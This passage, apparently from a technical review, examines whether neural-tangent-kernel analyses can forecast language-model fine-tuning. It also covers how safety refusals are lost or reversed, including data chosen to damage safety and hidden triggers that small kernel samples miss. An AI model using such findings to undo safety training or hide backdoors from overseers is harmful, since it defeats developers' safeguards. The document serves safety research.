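| Determiner ("the", "my") | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eigenvectors did better than the principal components on every feature except third person, 13 of the 14. The gradients may not explain this advantage. A weight matrix's contribution to the kernel depends partly on the activations that enter it. Here those activations come from inside the MLP, whereas the principal components were computed from the activations that pass between layers. Part of the advantage could come from this difference. Principal components of the MLP's own activations would have been a more informative baseline.

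Lin notes that the model and test set are small, the stories are unusually simple, and the results are correlational. No experiment changed the model along an eigenvector to see whether its behaviour changed. The grammatical features were also common, each appearing in about 3% of passages or more. A hidden trigger would be much rarer, and its feature might not be among the top 25 eigenvectors.

### Learning outside the top eigenvectors

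In fact, most later learning may take place outside the top eigenvectors. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, measure which eigenvalues contribute to the current fall in the loss. Let g now be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to all the outputs. A small step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss by about η(g · Kg). Nikolaou and colleagues divide g · Kg by the size of the errors and the size of the kernel to get the spectral position:

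(g · Kg) / (‖g‖² · trace K)

Suppose a kernel has eigenvalues 9 and 1, so its trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, is 10. The spectral position is 0.9 when all the remaining error lies along the first eigenvector and 0.1 when it all lies along the second. The formula resembles kernel-target alignment, with the remaining error in place of the correct answers. Alignment can rise while spectral position falls, because training removes the errors that the kernel makes easy to correct, which lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and leaves the others.

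A developer can calculate the spectral position without building the kernel. Its numerator is the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, and the kernel's trace is the sum of the squared lengths of the output gradients. Measuring the spectral position throughout training less than doubled the compute and memory needed.

Nikolaou and colleagues trained language models of several sizes, with Meta's Llama 2 architecture, on short stories and on predicting the next pixel of an image. Spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in the smaller models but kept falling in the larger ones, which also reached a lower loss. The same ordering by size appeared in vision transformers trained with muP, so it probably isn't a side effect of wider networks learning features less strongly.

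One experiment isolated the role of features by freezing every layer except the last. Spectral position fell further with pretrained features than with random ones, at every model size and on both datasets. When all the layers were trainable, the trace of the kernel also grew, which offset roughly a factor of ten of the fall in spectral position. With frozen random features, the trace stayed constant. A kernel fixed early in pretraining would miss this growth and so underestimate how fast the model can still learn subtle patterns.

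These results are also correlational, and Nikolaou and colleagues call for interventions to test the mechanism. They decompose the effect of a plain gradient step, but they trained the model with AdamW, which takes different steps. Spectral position is an average, so it doesn't identify which patterns the model is learning. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about methods that keep only the top eigenvectors, which may describe what the model learned early better than what it is learning now.

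### One step of language-model fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland apply the one-step formula to language models by splitting it into three parts. After one training step on a prompt x, the change in the log-probabilities of the next token on another prompt x′ is approximately

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x)

G(x) is the error on the training prompt, which is the model's probability for each token, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. K(x′, x) is the kernel table, which converts this error into changes in the logits on x′. A(x′) converts those logit changes into changes in log-probability by subtracting their weighted average from each, using the model's current probabilities as weights.

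Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". On the training prompt, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 10%, and the correct answer is "Sorry", so G is (−0.9, 0.9). Let the learning rate be 0.1, and suppose K carries the full change from the training prompt over to x′. On x′, the logit for "Sorry" then rises by 0.09 and the logit for "Sure" falls by 0.09. If the probability of "Sorry" on x′ was 20% before the update, it is about 23% afterwards.

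For a longer response, the calculation sums such terms over the training response, holding the earlier words of the observed response fixed. It therefore gives the change in probability of a response the researcher has chosen, but it can't list the new responses that training has made likely.

Some of what the decomposition explains doesn't depend on the kernel. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland use a "squeezing effect" to explain why prolonged DPO can make even the preferred response less likely. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down only the last. The gradient raises the other two logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely response gains most. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the probabilities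 are about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. If the preferred response was the one at 9%, its probability has roughly halved.

Ren and Sutherland assume that relative influence stays roughly stable so that they can follow influence over many steps, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* supports this assumption with the digit experiment. Suppose a training example has similarities of 4, 2 and 1 to three other inputs. A constant kernel keeps these numbers, while a kernel that changes only in scale might turn them into 12, 6 and 3. If only the ranking is stable, they could also become 40, 5 and 1, and the example's influence on the first input would grow from twice its influence on the second to eight times.

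The digit experiment measured influence by the overall size of each kernel table, which discards the signs of its entries. If every entry changed sign, training on a refusal would make refusals elsewhere less likely instead of more likely, but the measured influence would be the same. A stable ranking is therefore enough to find the prompts that a training example affects most, but not to predict whether the effect is good or bad.

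*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) credits Ren and Sutherland with validating the assumption for language-model fine-tuning. It also adopts the hypothesis that influence after pretraining resembles influence during pretraining, which is a much larger extrapolation because most features form during pretraining. An earlier paper by Ren and others, *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023), found that the kernel of a pretrained network changed more slowly during fine-tuning than that of a randomly initialized one. But it measured changes between consecutive steps, and small changes in the same direction can add up.

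A stronger assumption is that the kernel changes almost only in scale. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* that the kernel's cosine similarity with its starting value stayed above 0.99 in a LoRA fine-tuning run. They prove that training then follows the original kernel at a varying speed, plus a disturbance. When the similarity is at least 0.99, the disturbance is at most about 14% of η‖K‖‖g‖.

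That bound is a fraction of η‖K‖‖g‖, the largest effect the kernel could have on an error of that size. If the error lies along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 1% of ‖K‖, the kernel's effect is only 1% of that maximum, and the bound permits a disturbance 14 times as large. Nikolaou and colleagues' results suggest that errors move towards eigenvectors with small eigenvalues as pretraining proceeds. A cosine similarity of 0.99 can therefore leave the forecast for subtle patterns almost unconstrained.

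### The cost of computing the kernel

Recomputing the full kernel of a language model is impractical because it requires a gradient for every logit at every position. Lin calculates that the gradients for 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million weights would take up 40,000 gigabytes. Gemma-3-270M has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so by the same calculation its gradients for Lin's 1,024 passages would take up about 290 million gigabytes, even with only one position per passage.

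Lin avoids storing them by using the Lanczos method, which only requires multiplying the kernel by a series of vectors. Finding the top 25 eigenvectors takes about 50 such products. Lin also works with the 640 values in the model's final hidden layer instead of the 262,144 logits. This loses nothing for the weights in earlier layers, because a fixed matrix converts those values into logits. The Lanczos method, however, leaves out the patterns with smaller eigenvalues.

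Another shortcut is to use only some of the weights. Wang and colleagues use only the gradients of the matrices that LoRA adds. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, these gradients have about 0.5% as many entries as the full gradient. The resulting kernel is the right one for LoRA training, but it omits most of the weights that full fine-tuning would change. The choice of layers can also matter a great deal. In Lin's small transformer, the kernels of different layers differed in size by orders of magnitude, so the largest ones dominated the total.

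Random projection compresses each gradient into a shorter list of p numbers while roughly preserving inner products. The typical error is about 1/√p of the product of the two gradients' lengths, or 1% for p = 10,000. This is accurate enough to find the most similar examples, but it hides similarities much smaller than 1%, which may matter to a developer if thousands of training examples each slightly affect the same behaviour.

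Wang and colleagues also take one gradient of the sum of all the model's outputs, instead of one gradient per output. The inner product of two such gradients contains the terms they want, which compare each output with itself, and cross terms that compare different outputs. They found that gradients for different outputs were nearly orthogonal, with similarities below 0.02, and conclude that summing the outputs preserves the relative sizes of the kernel's entries.

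Small cross terms can still matter because there are so many of them. With 1,000 outputs, there are 1,000 wanted terms and 999,000 cross terms. If every gradient had length 1 and every cross term were 0.01, the cross terms would add up to 9,990, while the wanted terms could total at most 1,000. The approximation therefore needs the cross terms to cancel as well as to be small. Summing the outputs also causes a problem if they are logits, because raising every logit by the same amount changes the sum without changing any probability. Giving each logit a random sign before adding them up would make the cross terms cancel on average.

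Wang and colleagues used their kernel to choose 9,000 general training examples to add to 1,000 from a specialist field such as medicine or law. Training on this mix raised a Llama 3 model's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 points for the specialist examples alone. The method is evidently useful for choosing data, but randomly chosen general examples also helped, and choosing data well doesn't require accurate values for individual kernel entries.

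Researchers also save computation by looking at less text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* keeps only the first token of the answer, which discards any effect on the rest of the reply. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* used just 50 inputs because of the memory required. A sample that small can easily miss rare inputs, such as those containing a hidden trigger. If it does, the developer learns nothing about how the model responds to the trigger, even by recomputing the kernel after every step.

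## How far the kernel moves in language-model training

Recomputing a language model's kernel takes a lot of compute, so a developer needs to know how inaccurate the old one has become. Several groups have measured this, and their results for supervised fine-tuning seem to contradict each other. Part of the disagreement arises because "kernel drift" can refer to at least four quantities.

### Four measures of change

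Let K₀ be the kernel matrix on a fixed set of inputs before training, and K₁ the matrix on the same inputs afterwards. Their cosine is

cos(K₀, K₁) = ⟨K₀, K₁⟩ / (‖K₀‖ · ‖K₁‖)

where ⟨K₀, K₁⟩ means: multiply matching entries and add up. The cosine ignores changes in overall scale, and values close to 1 can be misleading. If the two kernels have the same norm, their difference has a norm of √(2 − 2cos) times that. A cosine of 0.98 therefore leaves a difference of 20%, and a cosine of 0.92 a difference of 40%.

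The cosine also depends mostly on what all the inputs have in common. Suppose half the requests in a set are harmful, and both the harmful and the harmless ones are split evenly between English and French. Before training, the kernel is 11 for two requests that are both harmful or both harmless, and 9 for a mixed pair. After training, it is 11 for two requests in the same language and 9 otherwise. The kernel has lost all information about harm, but the cosine between the kernels before and after training is still 0.99.

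The entrywise relative change is

|K₁(x, x′) − K₀(x, x′)| / |K₀(x, x′)|

In the example above, half the entries change by about 20%. Relative change also increases when the kernel grows in scale. If every entry doubles, each has a relative change of 1, while the cosine stays at 1. Relative change is unreliable for entries that start near zero. An entry that goes from 0.01 to 0.03 has a relative change of 2, which was Malladi and colleagues' limit for the average entry.

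Measuring feature rotation requires no gradients. Researchers record a layer's activations on the same inputs before and after training, find the few directions in which the activations are largest each time, and calculate the angles between the two sets of directions. But if training rotates all the features together, the angles are large even though every inner product between features stays the same. The eNTK also depends on the layers after the features, which this measure leaves out.

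The remaining measure compares the tuned model with its linearization when both use the final weights. The linearized model's logits are converted into probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far these are from the tuned model's probabilities. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

A small divergence does not show that training with a fixed kernel would have reached the same weights, because the final weights come from the real training run. Suppose a run with several stages takes the two-weight network from u = v = 1 to u = 3 and v = 1. The linearized model gives a slope of 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, the same as the real network, but the kernel's coefficient has grown from 2 to 10. Training the linearized model itself to a slope of 3 would have moved both weights to 2, where the real network has a slope of 4.

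### Pretraining

Pretraining moves both weights and features a long way. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models with 124 million to 4.5 billion weights on web text, using six optimizers. After 5,000 steps, the smallest model's weights and hidden states (the activations that pass between layers) were far from their initial values under every optimizer.

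Models trained with different optimizers make very similar errors. Two models trained on the same data, one with Adam and one with Muon, a newer optimizer, differed in loss by about 0.07 on nearly every validation batch. A shared kernel fixed at their common starting weights does not explain this similarity, because the models' features moved during training and models trained with different optimizers became less alike internally as training went on. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence that two models have similar kernels.

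Zhang and colleagues did not compute the NTK, so their result does not quantify kernel drift. A shared rotation could explain some of the hidden states' movement, though it is hard to see how a model could learn language while keeping the similarities it had at random initialization.

Earlier measurements on image networks, such as those by Zhou and colleagues, showed the kernel changing quickly at first and then more slowly. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a vision transformer trained for 800 passes through its data. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 passes and looked almost constant after about 200, but it covered only ten inputs. A language model's kernel may not settle in the same way, because pretraining keeps supplying new text instead of repeating the same examples hundreds of times.

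### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

The most direct comparison of RLVR with SFT is by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They investigated why RLVR often improves a model on problems it can already solve but does little for harder ones. They hypothesised that RLVR is lazy, so the model can only use the features it already has.

They first tested the idea on handwritten digits. They pretrained a network on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The more uneven the pretraining data, the less the initial kernel matched the labels of the rare digits, and the longer the network took to learn those digits during reinforcement learning.

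Nguyen and colleagues took publicly released language models and linearized each one around the model it had been tuned from. GRPO and DAPO in the table are reinforcement learning algorithms. The second-to-last column shows the percentage of weights that training left unchanged, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The last column shows the percentage that *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had reported for the same models.

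| Starting model | Tuned model | Method | KL divergence | Unchanged (2026 paper) | Unchanged (2025 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 12.73 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 17.95 | 69.5% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 0.060 | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO | 0.125 | 45.5% | 45.5% |
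| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 0.042 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | DAPO | 0.052 | 79.3% | 79.3% |

If the divergence is per token and uses natural logarithms, a value of 0.042 means that the linearized model gives a typical token from the tuned model about 4% less probability than the tuned model does. A value of 12.73 means it gives the token about 340,000 times less probability. The linearization did worse than uniform guessing for both SFT models, since guessing uniformly over Qwen's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would give a divergence of at most 11.9.

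The choice of starting model does not explain the gap. Two of the tuned models started from Qwen3-8B-Base, and the divergence was 0.042 for the one trained with reinforcement learning and 17.95 for the one trained with SFT.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures. The leading directions of the activations rotated much less under RLVR than under SFT. They also computed the eNTK of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 examples, using the weights of its MLP layers. The relative changes in the kernel's entries clustered near zero after RLVR but were spread widely after SFT. These measures have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the RLVR runs changed the kernel less.

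It is harder to judge how well the linearization describes what RLVR changed, because the table does not report the divergence between the tuned model and its starting model. If that divergence were also about 0.05, the linearization's 0.042 would be only slightly better than the starting model's value. The same problem affects the paper's finding that the linearized and tuned models gave closely correlated log-probabilities to individual tokens. Malladi and colleagues avoided it by measuring how much of fine-tuning's improvement the linearized model recovered.

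The approximation also weakened in long runs. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. After 512 steps, the model solved 69.9% of the problems in another test, OlympiadBench, at least once in 128 attempts, up from 68.8%. Training on easy problems instead lowered that share to 66.4%.

They then continued the training on hard problems to 2,048 steps. The linearization began to break down, and the model got worse at problems it had been able to solve but solved more of those the starting model could not. The model was apparently leaving the lazy regime as it gained new abilities and lost old ones, which is when a developer would most want a reliable forecast. However, they ran each configuration only once, and 512 steps on hard problems lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's OlympiadBench score from 61.0% to 57.8%.

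### What the unchanged weights show

Nguyen and colleagues cite the percentage of unchanged weights as further evidence that RLVR keeps a model close to its starting point. The percentages as printed do not support this, because the supervised fine-tuned model Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT is listed at 69.5%, higher than two of the four RLVR models.

The 69.5% figure looks like a copying error. Zhu and colleagues' table lists 0.6% for that model and 69.5% for the one in the next row, which was trained from it with GRPO. With this correction, the column does show the claimed difference. In their longer list of models, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36% to 92%.

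Even the corrected figures are weak evidence about the kernel, because they depend heavily on rounding. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format loses any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, Adam would need about 26 steps in the same direction to cross it.

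During training, a 32-bit copy of the weights records these small updates. In a GRPO run on a model with 30 billion weights, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of the weights in this copy stayed the same in an average step. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared from the 16-bit weights too. They argue that rounding does not fully explain the sparsity, because largely the same weights visibly change across datasets and algorithms.

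Zhu and colleagues also measured how far training rotates the leading directions of the weight matrices. In one comparison, they used versions of Qwen3-14B-Base trained separately with SFT and reinforcement learning to similar mathematical ability. SFT rotated the weights more, so its larger changes do not simply reflect greater improvement at mathematics. They found little rotation in Llama-3-8B models tuned with DPO and a related method, which suggests that preference training can also change the weights only slightly. The kernel could still change, because small changes across billions of weights can add up.

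### Straight training paths

Weights can also be "linear" in the sense that they change by about the same amount at every step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight during an RLVR run. The fit explained more than 70% of the variance for over 70% of the weights. For SFT of the same starting model, it typically explained about 40%, while a line fitted to a random walk with no trend explains about 44% on average. The log-probabilities of fixed responses also changed almost linearly.

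A network's kernel can change even when its weights move in a straight line. When the two-weight network moves straight from u = v = 1 to u = v = 2, its kernel quadruples. The paper's theorem about straight paths assumes lazy training, so it can't be used as evidence that training is lazy.

The experiments help identify why the paths are straight. Raising the learning rate tenfold left them just as straight, although it made training less stable and lowered accuracy. Adding random noise to SFT made its paths straighter, up to a point. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that noisy rewards obscure rare patterns, so the model mainly learns frequent ones, which keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

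Straight paths through weight space are useful for forecasting even without a kernel. Extending the line from the starting model through the weights at step 300 gave models whose accuracy on competition mathematics rose until about step 900 on the line, then fell. A fixed kernel is supposed to allow this kind of forecast, but this one was tested only on benchmark accuracy.

### SFT runs with a stable kernel

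Other measurements suggest that SFT can leave the kernel largely unchanged. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, save memory by sending gradients through only some token positions. Their theory assumes a nearly fixed kernel. To check this, they fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and compared kernels before and after at four depths and five positions.

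The cosines ranged from 0.955 to 0.990, with a median of 0.980. They were highest near the end of the text and lowest 20 tokens from the end. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they ranged from 0.92 to 0.97. Almost all of that change happened in the first of four passes through the data. For kernels of equal norm, these cosines correspond to differences of 14% to 40%. On BoolQ, the weights moved by less than 1% overall, so a small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in the kernel.

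Kowsher and Chen acknowledge that their results do not establish exact laziness. There are also reasons to think that their figures understate the change in the eNTK:

- They built the kernels from hidden states instead of gradients. The eNTK depends on both features and gradients, so their kernel would miss any change in the gradients.
- A few patterns dominate their kernels. Across three models, the sum of the eigenvalues was only 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest one. At 1.5, the leading eigenvector accounts for at least 80% of the kernel's squared norm, so a high cosine mainly shows that this one pattern survived.
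- They measured the kernels in runs that sent gradients through only the last 100 positions. In a separate test on ARC-Challenge, this kind of training lowered accuracy on four other benchmarks by 1.5 points on average, compared with 6.6 points for ordinary full fine-tuning.

The other main evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose data-selection method relies on the kernel keeping its direction. Besides the LoRA run already described, they tracked two models for ten passes through data from finance, medicine, law and psychology. The average cosine similarity to the starting kernel was mostly above 0.99 and never below 0.978. With full fine-tuning on financial text, it was at least 0.985 in all four models they tested. In one LoRA run it fell to 0.959 after the first pass and returned to 0.999 after the second, so a check at the end of training can miss a temporary change.

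These kernels use gradients, so they are closer to what the theory requires. But in the tests of full fine-tuning and long training, they covered only 100 inputs, all from the same financial task. Prompts that share a format and subject probably have a lot in common, and the cosine weights that common part most heavily. None of the measurements covered refusals or hidden triggers.

### Why the SFT results disagree

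Nobody has applied all of these measures to the same SFT run, so the cause of the disagreement has to be inferred. Nguyen and colleagues studied SFT models trained by other groups and do not report the amount of data, number of steps or learning rate used.

Run length alone is a poor explanation for how far the kernel moves. Wang and colleagues extended a run to 50 passes through the data, and the cosine stayed at about 0.998 or higher. Once a model fits a small dataset, though, there is little error left to move the weights. In the long RLVR run on hard problems, the model kept making errors and its linearization got worse. The number of steps probably matters less than how long large errors persist.

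The amount of data is a more plausible cause. On the question-sorting task TREC, Malladi and colleagues found a much larger relative change with 64 examples per class than with 16. Wang and colleagues use only 1,000 examples per domain in their standard setup. Huang and colleagues also note that the evidence for their stability assumption comes from full fine-tuning over limited horizons.

Differences in learning rate don't explain the conflicting SFT results, at least over the range tested. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, their cosine stayed above 0.998, and at a hundred times the usual rate, training failed. But the cosine may miss some effects. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small BERT language model on about 1,000 sentences, its kernel became more aligned with the correct answers, and larger learning rates moved more of that alignment into the leading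 eigenvectors.

The learning rate is a bigger problem for the comparison between SFT and RLVR. Reinforcement learning typically uses smaller learning rates because larger ones make training unstable. Nguyen and colleagues compared released models that were not trained at matched learning rates, so some of the difference they found may come from the learning rate rather than the type of training.

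How far the kernel moves probably depends a great deal on how much the training data differs from what the model would write itself. In RLVR, the model learns from its own responses, which consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability, whereas SFT can train it on tokens to which it assigns very low probability. When the correct token has a probability of 90%, the slope of the loss with respect to its logit is −0.1, while at 1% it is −0.99. The linear approximation is less accurate when this slope is large in magnitude, which is why Malladi and colleagues' theorem assumes it is small.

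*Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. It reports that fine-tuning chat models on questions and answers alone steadily moved their behaviour away from the original and made their reasoning worse. Nguyen and colleagues' SFT models had to learn long chains of reasoning, a much larger change than learning to answer yes or no on BoolQ. However, text from another model is not enough by itself to move the kernel, because Wang and colleagues trained on explanations written by GPT-4o-mini.

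The choice of output also matters. Nguyen and colleagues' divergence covers the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, while Kowsher and Chen's kernel covers only the hidden states. A model could keep similar hidden states for two questions and still change how the later layers use them.

The measures could give conflicting results even on the same run. Suppose the linearized model gets every change in a logit wrong by 20%. If fine-tuning changes a logit by 1, the error is only 0.2. If it changes the logit by 50, the error is 10, which can produce a divergence of around 10. The linearization can therefore fail completely even with a cosine of 0.98, if fine-tuning changes the logits a lot.

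The most likely explanation is that SFT on a small dataset of familiar tasks preserves the kernel's main pattern, while SFT that teaches a model a new way of responding moves the model well outside the range where the linear approximation holds. To test this, researchers could fine-tune the same model separately on each kind of data, with the same learning rate and number of tokens, and report the cosine and the divergence.

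The table lists the main measurements and the conclusions they support.

| Training | Measure | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, GPT-style models | Cosine of weights and hidden states with their starting values | Far from the start after 5,000 steps | Rejecting a kernel fixed at random initialization |
| RLVR, four released models | Divergence from the linearization | 0.042 to 0.125 | Approximating typical outputs once the final weights are known |
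| RLVR, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Entrywise change in the eNTK on 256 examples | Clustered near zero | Reusing the starting kernel on similar inputs after a run of ordinary length |
| RLVR on hard problems, up to 2,048 steps | Fit of the linearization | Weakens as training continues | Checking the kernel again during long runs |
| RLVR, models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights | Straightness of the weights' paths | Typically above 70% of variance explained | Extrapolating weights over a limited range |
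| SFT for long reasoning, two released models | Divergence from the linearization | 12.73 and 17.95 | Rejecting linearization around the starting model for these runs |
| SFT of LLaMA-3-8B on BoolQ and ARC-Challenge | Cosine of hidden-state kernels | 0.955 to 0.990 and 0.92 to 0.97 | Expecting broad similarities between hidden states to survive |
| SFT on a single domain, LoRA or full | Cosine of the eNTK | Mostly above 0.99 | Choosing training data from the starting kernel in that domain |
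| RLVR and SFT, released models | Share of weights unchanged in 16-bit storage | 36% to 92% and 0.6% to 18.8% | No conclusion about the kernel |

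## Whether the kernel picture predicts safety lost in fine-tuning

A model can stop refusing harmful requests even if its kernel never changes. The kernel determines how strongly training on each example changes each output, and enough changes in the same direction will turn a refusal into an answer. Small kernel drift therefore doesn't guarantee that a model stays safe. Developers need to know whether they can use a kernel computed before fine-tuning to predict which refusals the model will lose, and when.

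### From the kernel to the probability of a safe reply

Huang and colleagues derive how their alignment score changes in one training step. In the simplest case, the reply is a single token. Let p be the probability that the reply is acceptable, a the model's token probabilities given that it is acceptable, and b those given that it is not. The model's overall token probabilities are then p·a + (1 − p)·b. Let q be the token probabilities in the training data.

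1. A training step changes the logits by about η · K[q − p·a − (1 − p)·b], which is the kernel applied to the gap between the data and the model.
2. The resulting change in p is p(1 − p) times the average logit change of acceptable tokens (weighted by a) minus that of unacceptable tokens (weighted by b).
3. Combining the two gives

Δp ≈ η · p(1 − p) · (a − b) · K[q − p·a − (1 − p)·b]

Huang and colleagues call (a − b) · Kq the driving force. It is positive if the training data resemble the model's acceptable replies more than its unacceptable ones, as measured by the kernel. They call the rest the rebound force. If the kernel treats each token as similar only to itself, the rebound force is

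−p · Σa² + (1 − p) · Σb²

This lowers p when p is near 1 and raises it when p is near 0. The effect is also stronger when the replies vary less. The sum Σa² is 1 if the model always refuses in the same way, and 0.1 if it divides its refusals evenly among ten tokens. The two forces cancel exactly when the training data match the model's current replies, so the model does not drift back by itself, as the name might suggest.

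The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the same logit change affects p about 25 times less when the model nearly always refuses. Suppose the only tokens are "Sorry" and "Sure", the kernel is fixed as above, and a developer trains the model on "Sure" with a learning rate of 0.01. The probability of refusing takes about 116 steps to fall from 99.9% to 99%, another 125 to reach 90%, and another 154 to reach 50%. The gap between the two logits shrinks by 2.2 to 2.4 in each period. A small safety test would show almost no change for the first 116 steps and then a collapse in refusals, although the kernel stayed the same throughout.

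In longer replies, the formula applies at every position, and p becomes the probability that the reply will be acceptable given the tokens so far. Once a reply begins with "I'm sorry, but I can't", p is close to 1 and later tokens hardly affect the score. This fits Qi and colleagues' 2024 finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. The factor p(1 − p) explains the pattern better than the higher probability of short openings, which Huang and colleagues propose, because the probabilities of all openings of a given length add up to 1.

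Huang and colleagues need their stable-kernel assumption only to apply this one-step formula to a whole training run.

### Reversal, narrow data and relearning

Huang and colleagues compared the theory's predictions with the results of full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They used base models, which have had no chat training, and first taught them to follow instructions. They left Qwen3-8B out of the refusal tests because its released weights already include safety training, but used it to study emergent misalignment and the sentiment of film reviews.

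In the reversal experiment, models were trained on 8,192 safe answers and then on 8,192 unsafe ones. The share of safe answers quickly fell back to its original level, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained on misaligned answers also recovered after a few steps on benign ones.

One experiment tested the effect of narrow data by training Llama and Gemma to refuse, using four datasets of increasing variety. The narrowest used one fixed sentence for every refusal, and the most varied had answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower data reached lower safety rates. Even when models started from the same safety rate, those trained on narrower data lost safety faster in later training, including on data that had nothing to do with safety. This is what the rebound force predicts. However, the two most varied datasets also differed in content, because they contained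 full answers written by another model instead of stock refusals.

The third experiment reversed the safety training until a model's safety rate was within half a percentage point of its original value, then repeated the safety training. Models with more initial safety training relearned faster, so the reversal had evidently not erased all the effects of that training. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the base model gave a typical token of the safe answers a probability of about 25%. After 1,024 steps of training on those answers and a reversal to about the original safety rate, the model gave it about 35%.

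The theory can explain the faster relearning with a fixed kernel. Reverse training restores p but not the probabilities within each kind of reply, a and b, and these affect the driving force when the safety training resumes. But any new features created in the first round of training would also speed up relearning. Huang and colleagues did not compute the kernel, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

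They call their experiments "consistency evidence" rather than measurements of the forces, because the forces depend on quantities too large to measure in a language model. Their learning rates were also small, at most 0.000001, which probably kept the kernel more stable than ordinary fine-tuning would. They suggest that lasting alignment would probably require training that leaves the regime their theory describes.

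### Training paths that bend towards safety-sensitive weights

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also damage safety, which seems odd if safety depends on a small part of the model. A random update to n weights has about d/n of its squared length in any given d-dimensional subspace. With 1,000 safety-sensitive directions among three billion weights, this fraction is less than a millionth.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training paths bend towards the sensitive directions even if they start at right angles to them. They measure the loss of safety as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers. Near the original weights, this loss is approximately quadratic in the weight change, and the Fisher information matrix gives its curvature. This matrix measures how strongly moving the weights in each direction affects the answer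 probabilities.

Let v be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H its matrix of second derivatives, both at the starting weights. After a short training time t (steps multiplied by learning rate), gradient descent has moved the weights by about

w − w₀ ≈ −t·v + (t²/2)·Hv

Springer and colleagues assume three conditions:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: a small number of directions contain nearly all of the Fisher matrix's curvature.
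2. Initial orthogonality: v has almost no component along these directions.
3. Curvature coupling: Hv has a substantial component along them.

The term in t then contributes almost nothing to safety loss, while the term in t² moves the weights along the sensitive directions. Safety loss grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If v pointed partly along the sensitive directions from the start, safety loss would grow with t², and doubling the time would multiply it by only 4.

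The proof does not fully establish the fourth-power law, because it leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ at short times. The law is still plausible when v initially has no effect on the safe answers. Their log-probabilities then change by order t², and the average loss grows with the square of that change. A complete proof would have to show that the omitted terms do not cancel this growth.

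Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets. Another model then rated the chat models' replies to 520 harmful requests for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows most of the results.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
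| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 instructions selected to damage safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Advice to take financial risks | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems made Qwen much more harmful but had little effect on LLaMA. Springer and colleagues state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of LLaMA's LoRA runs had harmfulness scores of 1.10, just below the original model's 1.11.

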